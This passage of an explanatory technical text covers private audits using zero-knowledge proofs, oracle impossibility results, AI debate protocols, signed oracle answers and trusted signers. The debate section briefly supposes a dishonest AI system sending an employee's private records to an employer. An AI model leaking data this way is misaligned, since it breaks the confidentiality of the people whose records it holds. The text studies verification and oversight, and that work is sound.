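If α and β are 1 per cent each, ε must be above 0.34. Only about 37 per cent of tables have exactly one all-zero row, so in those tables the verifier recovers the witness more than nine times out of ten. It does this by testing each row named in its own questions.

Settling for computational soundness does not avoid the problem, because the cheat does little more work than an honest prover.

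### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out even witness hiding, which only requires that the verifier does not learn a complete witness, and therefore rules out zero knowledge too. It covers interactive protocols and slow verifiers. But it applies only to methods that would work for every oracle, and it does not cover several kinds of audit.

If the table's entries had come from a hash function with public code, the claim would be about an ordinary computation. A circuit could compute the function, and any of the general proof systems in the earlier sections could prove the claim without revealing the row.

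The impossibility result also does not apply if there are few enough possible questions to answer them all in advance. Suppose a physician's judgement depends only on 200 general questions, such as whether someone with well-controlled epilepsy may work at heights. The employer could ask all 200 in advance and publish the answers as a lookup table. The employee's proof would then use the relevant rows without revealing which ones. A table would not work if the physician had to weigh the whole medical history, because there are far too many possible histories to list.

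Some oracles are also more regular than the table, whose entries are independent random bits. Similar molecules, for example, often give similar test results. The theorem does not rule out a private protocol that uses such regularities, though nobody seems to have found one for a real test.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gets around the limit on speed by assuming structure in the oracle or the computation. One protocol assumes the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, so the verifier needs to ask only one question. Others assume the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose an AI system reports 1,000 human judgements about a contract, and the verdict could change only if more than 100 of them were wrong. If that many were wrong, 50 random checks would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding no errors.

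Random checks like these do not protect a secret. If the partner checked one laboratory result by asking whether a molecule with a given structure binds to the target, the question would contain the structure.

### Debate between two AI systems

Debate is another way around the limit on speed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, study two competing AI models that try to convince a verifier with access to human judgement. For example, one model might set out its reasoning about a contract step by step. The other names a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. However long the contract is, the person needs to read only a fixed number of sentences. The verifier has to assume that one of the models is honest. Chen and colleagues add that the models need equal abilities and proper incentives to debate, which may not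 be realistic.

A second AI system does not make the audit private. If both systems held the employee's records, a dishonest one could send them to the employer. If only the first held them, the records would have to stay hidden from the second system and the employer together, because those two might cooperate.

Chiesa and colleagues show that this second arrangement also fails, by turning it into the case with one prover. Suppose the employer runs the opposing system's program on its own computer and passes messages between that program and the first system. The first system receives the same messages as before, but it is now the only prover, and the employer and the opponent together form a single verifier. This combined verifier makes the same decisions as before and has exactly the information that the opponent and the employer had between them. A private debate about the table would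 therefore give a private protocol with a single prover, which the theorem rules out.

The argument works only if the employer could feasibly run the opponent's program, so it does not cover debates in which the honest opponent needs more than polynomial time. Such an opponent might be able to find the all-zero row without help.

### Signed answers

The impossibility proof works because the auditor can check an oracle's answer only by asking the question again. A digital signature gives the auditor another way to check it. The signer has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check a signature on a text, but producing one for a new text is infeasible without the signing key.

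Schnorr's protocol, which proves knowledge of a secret exponent, becomes a signature scheme if the challenge is a hash of the first message and the text. If the laboratory's signing key is 3, its verification key is 2³ mod 23 = 8. To sign "molecule M, toxicity test: passed", the laboratory picks the nonce 6 and computes 2⁶ mod 23 = 18. If the hash of 18 and the text gives the challenge 5, the response is 6 + 5·3 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11. The signature is the pair (18, 10). Anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that 2¹⁰ and 18·8⁵ are both 12 modulo 23.

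If someone changed the text, the hash would change, say to 7. The response would then have to be 5, and finding it requires the signing key.

With signed answers, the company could send the partner a list of every question that D asked, each with its answer and signature. The partner could check the list without contacting the laboratory, but the questions contain the structure of the molecule. The company therefore keeps the list and proves in zero knowledge that it has one. The statement is now:

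there are a w and a list of signed answers such that D accepts x and w when it receives these answers, and every signature is valid.

Checking this requires no oracle, so it is an ordinary NP statement. The public part is x and the laboratory's verification key, and the witness is w and the whole list.

The partner needs only the verification key from the laboratory, and the time it needs grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. Signed answers therefore also avoid the limit on speed, without requiring an honest opponent or a robust computation. The idea of using signed oracle answers for fast verification comes from Chiesa and Tromer's 2010 paper, *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards*. The 2026 paper adds zero knowledge and extends the method to other oracles.

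Anonymous credential systems already use proofs about hidden signatures. A user proves that they hold an issuer's signature on personal data that meet some condition, without showing the data. According to *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025), recent work by Google and Microsoft uses zkSNARKs to do this with common types of signature, so issuers do not have to replace credentials they have already signed. An audit could probably use a laboratory's existing signature in the same way.

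### Where the soundness comes from

Every text has a valid signature, even a false answer that the signer never signed, because the signing procedure would produce one for any text. Suitable signatures therefore exist even for a toxic molecule, and an auditor would gain nothing from a perfectly sound proof that they exist, such as the effectively zero-knowledge proofs of the previous section. The auditor needs a proof with knowledge soundness, which shows that the prover has the signatures. Proofs about the contents of a perfectly hiding commitment need it too.

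Suppose a company gets a false claim accepted. The soundness argument then runs as follows:

1. The extractor recovers a structure w and a list of signed answers from the company.
2. D accepts w with these answers, and all the signatures are valid.
3. If every answer were genuine, the claim would be true.
4. At least one answer is therefore false and has a valid signature, although the laboratory signs only true answers. The company has forged a signature.

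Since forging signatures is infeasible, proving the false claim is too. The first step depends on a collision-resistant hash function, one for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The company encodes its proof as a long string, commits to it with a Merkle tree, and opens a few positions that the auditor picks at random. If the company could find collisions, it could change the string after seeing which positions the auditor picked.

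Signature schemes can also be built from collision-resistant hash functions, so the whole construction needs only the assumption that such functions exist. If the laboratory used a more common signature scheme based on discrete logarithms, a quantum computer could forge its answers.

A single run of the protocol may accept a false claim with probability up to about 3/4, so the parties repeat it. After 128 runs, the bound is (3/4)¹²⁸, or about 2⁻⁵³, which is small enough for a live auditor.

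The secrecy does not depend on the hash function's strength or the auditor's computing power. Each leaf of the tree is a statistically hiding commitment, and over all 128 runs a simulated exchange differs from a genuine one by at most 2⁻¹²¹ in statistical distance. Chiesa and colleagues kept the construction simple to show that it is possible, and they expect a modern hash-based argument to make it efficient.

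### Trusting the signer

The signer receives the questions, so it sees the parts of the secret that they contain. It has to keep those parts confidential, protect its signing key, and sign only genuine answers. It could collude with the company to certify anything, or with the partner to reveal the molecule.

The signer also has to know what it is signing. A company could send the laboratory a harmless compound under the name of its secret molecule, so the laboratory would have to confirm the structure of the sample before testing it. An employee could leave a page out of the medical records, so D could require the hospital's signature on the complete file. The employee would not have to show the file to the employer.

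In the mathematical model, an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but a physician may not. An employee could keep rewording the question until the physician gave a favourable answer, much as a bank might redraw the sample behind an explanation. The checking procedure should therefore fix the wording, and the physician should keep a record of earlier requests.

If the judge is an AI model, hardware can do the signing. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an auditing agent that runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The agent queries private data on behalf of a verifier and retains nothing afterwards. Its source code is public, and the hardware issues a signed report identifying the program being run. The agent creates a new signing key each time it starts, so no person ever has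 the key. The parties must trust the hardware's maker and the model's judgement instead of a person's discretion.

### When a signer is better than showing the auditor

In the medical example, there is a simpler solution. The physician could apply the rule and sign the sentence "fit to work at heights". The employer would learn nothing else, and nobody would need a zero-knowledge proof. The three possibilities compare as follows:

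| Arrangement | Who sees the secret | What the auditor relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The prover shows the auditor the secret | The auditor and any expert it consults | Its own check |
| The source signs the conclusion | The source | The source's honesty, and its application of the rule |
| The source signs answers and the prover adds a proof | The source, or several sources that each see a part | The sources' honesty, unforgeable signatures and collision-resistant hashing |

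The proof becomes useful when no single source can reach the conclusion alone. Suppose an employee's fitness for work depends on the judgements of a cardiologist, a neurologist and an eye specialist. Each could sign answers about one part of the records, and the employee could prove that the answers together satisfy the rule. No specialist would see the whole file, and the employer would not learn which condition was borderline. The same applies if an AI system's assessment combines hundreds of separate judgements by different people.

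Signed answers can also be used to prove claims that nobody had thought of when the source gave the answers. A company with a file of signed test results could prove one property of its molecule to one partner and a different property to another, without going back to the laboratory.

Signing makes most sense when the source already sees the secret and the auditor would have a reason to misuse it. For example, an occupational physician already reads medical records under a duty of confidentiality, and an employer who saw them might use them to decide whom to dismiss. If the company would have to reveal its molecule to a laboratory only for the audit, it might as well show it to an equally trustworthy auditor. That auditor could also ask a second expert if a result looked wrong, which the partner cannot do when both the questions and the answers are hidden.

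A stolen signing key would also do more damage when the answers are hidden. If the partner could see the answers, it could ask the laboratory which ones the laboratory had given. A zero-knowledge proof hides them, so the partner cannot tell whether any were forged and would have to reject every proof under that key that it could not date to before the theft.
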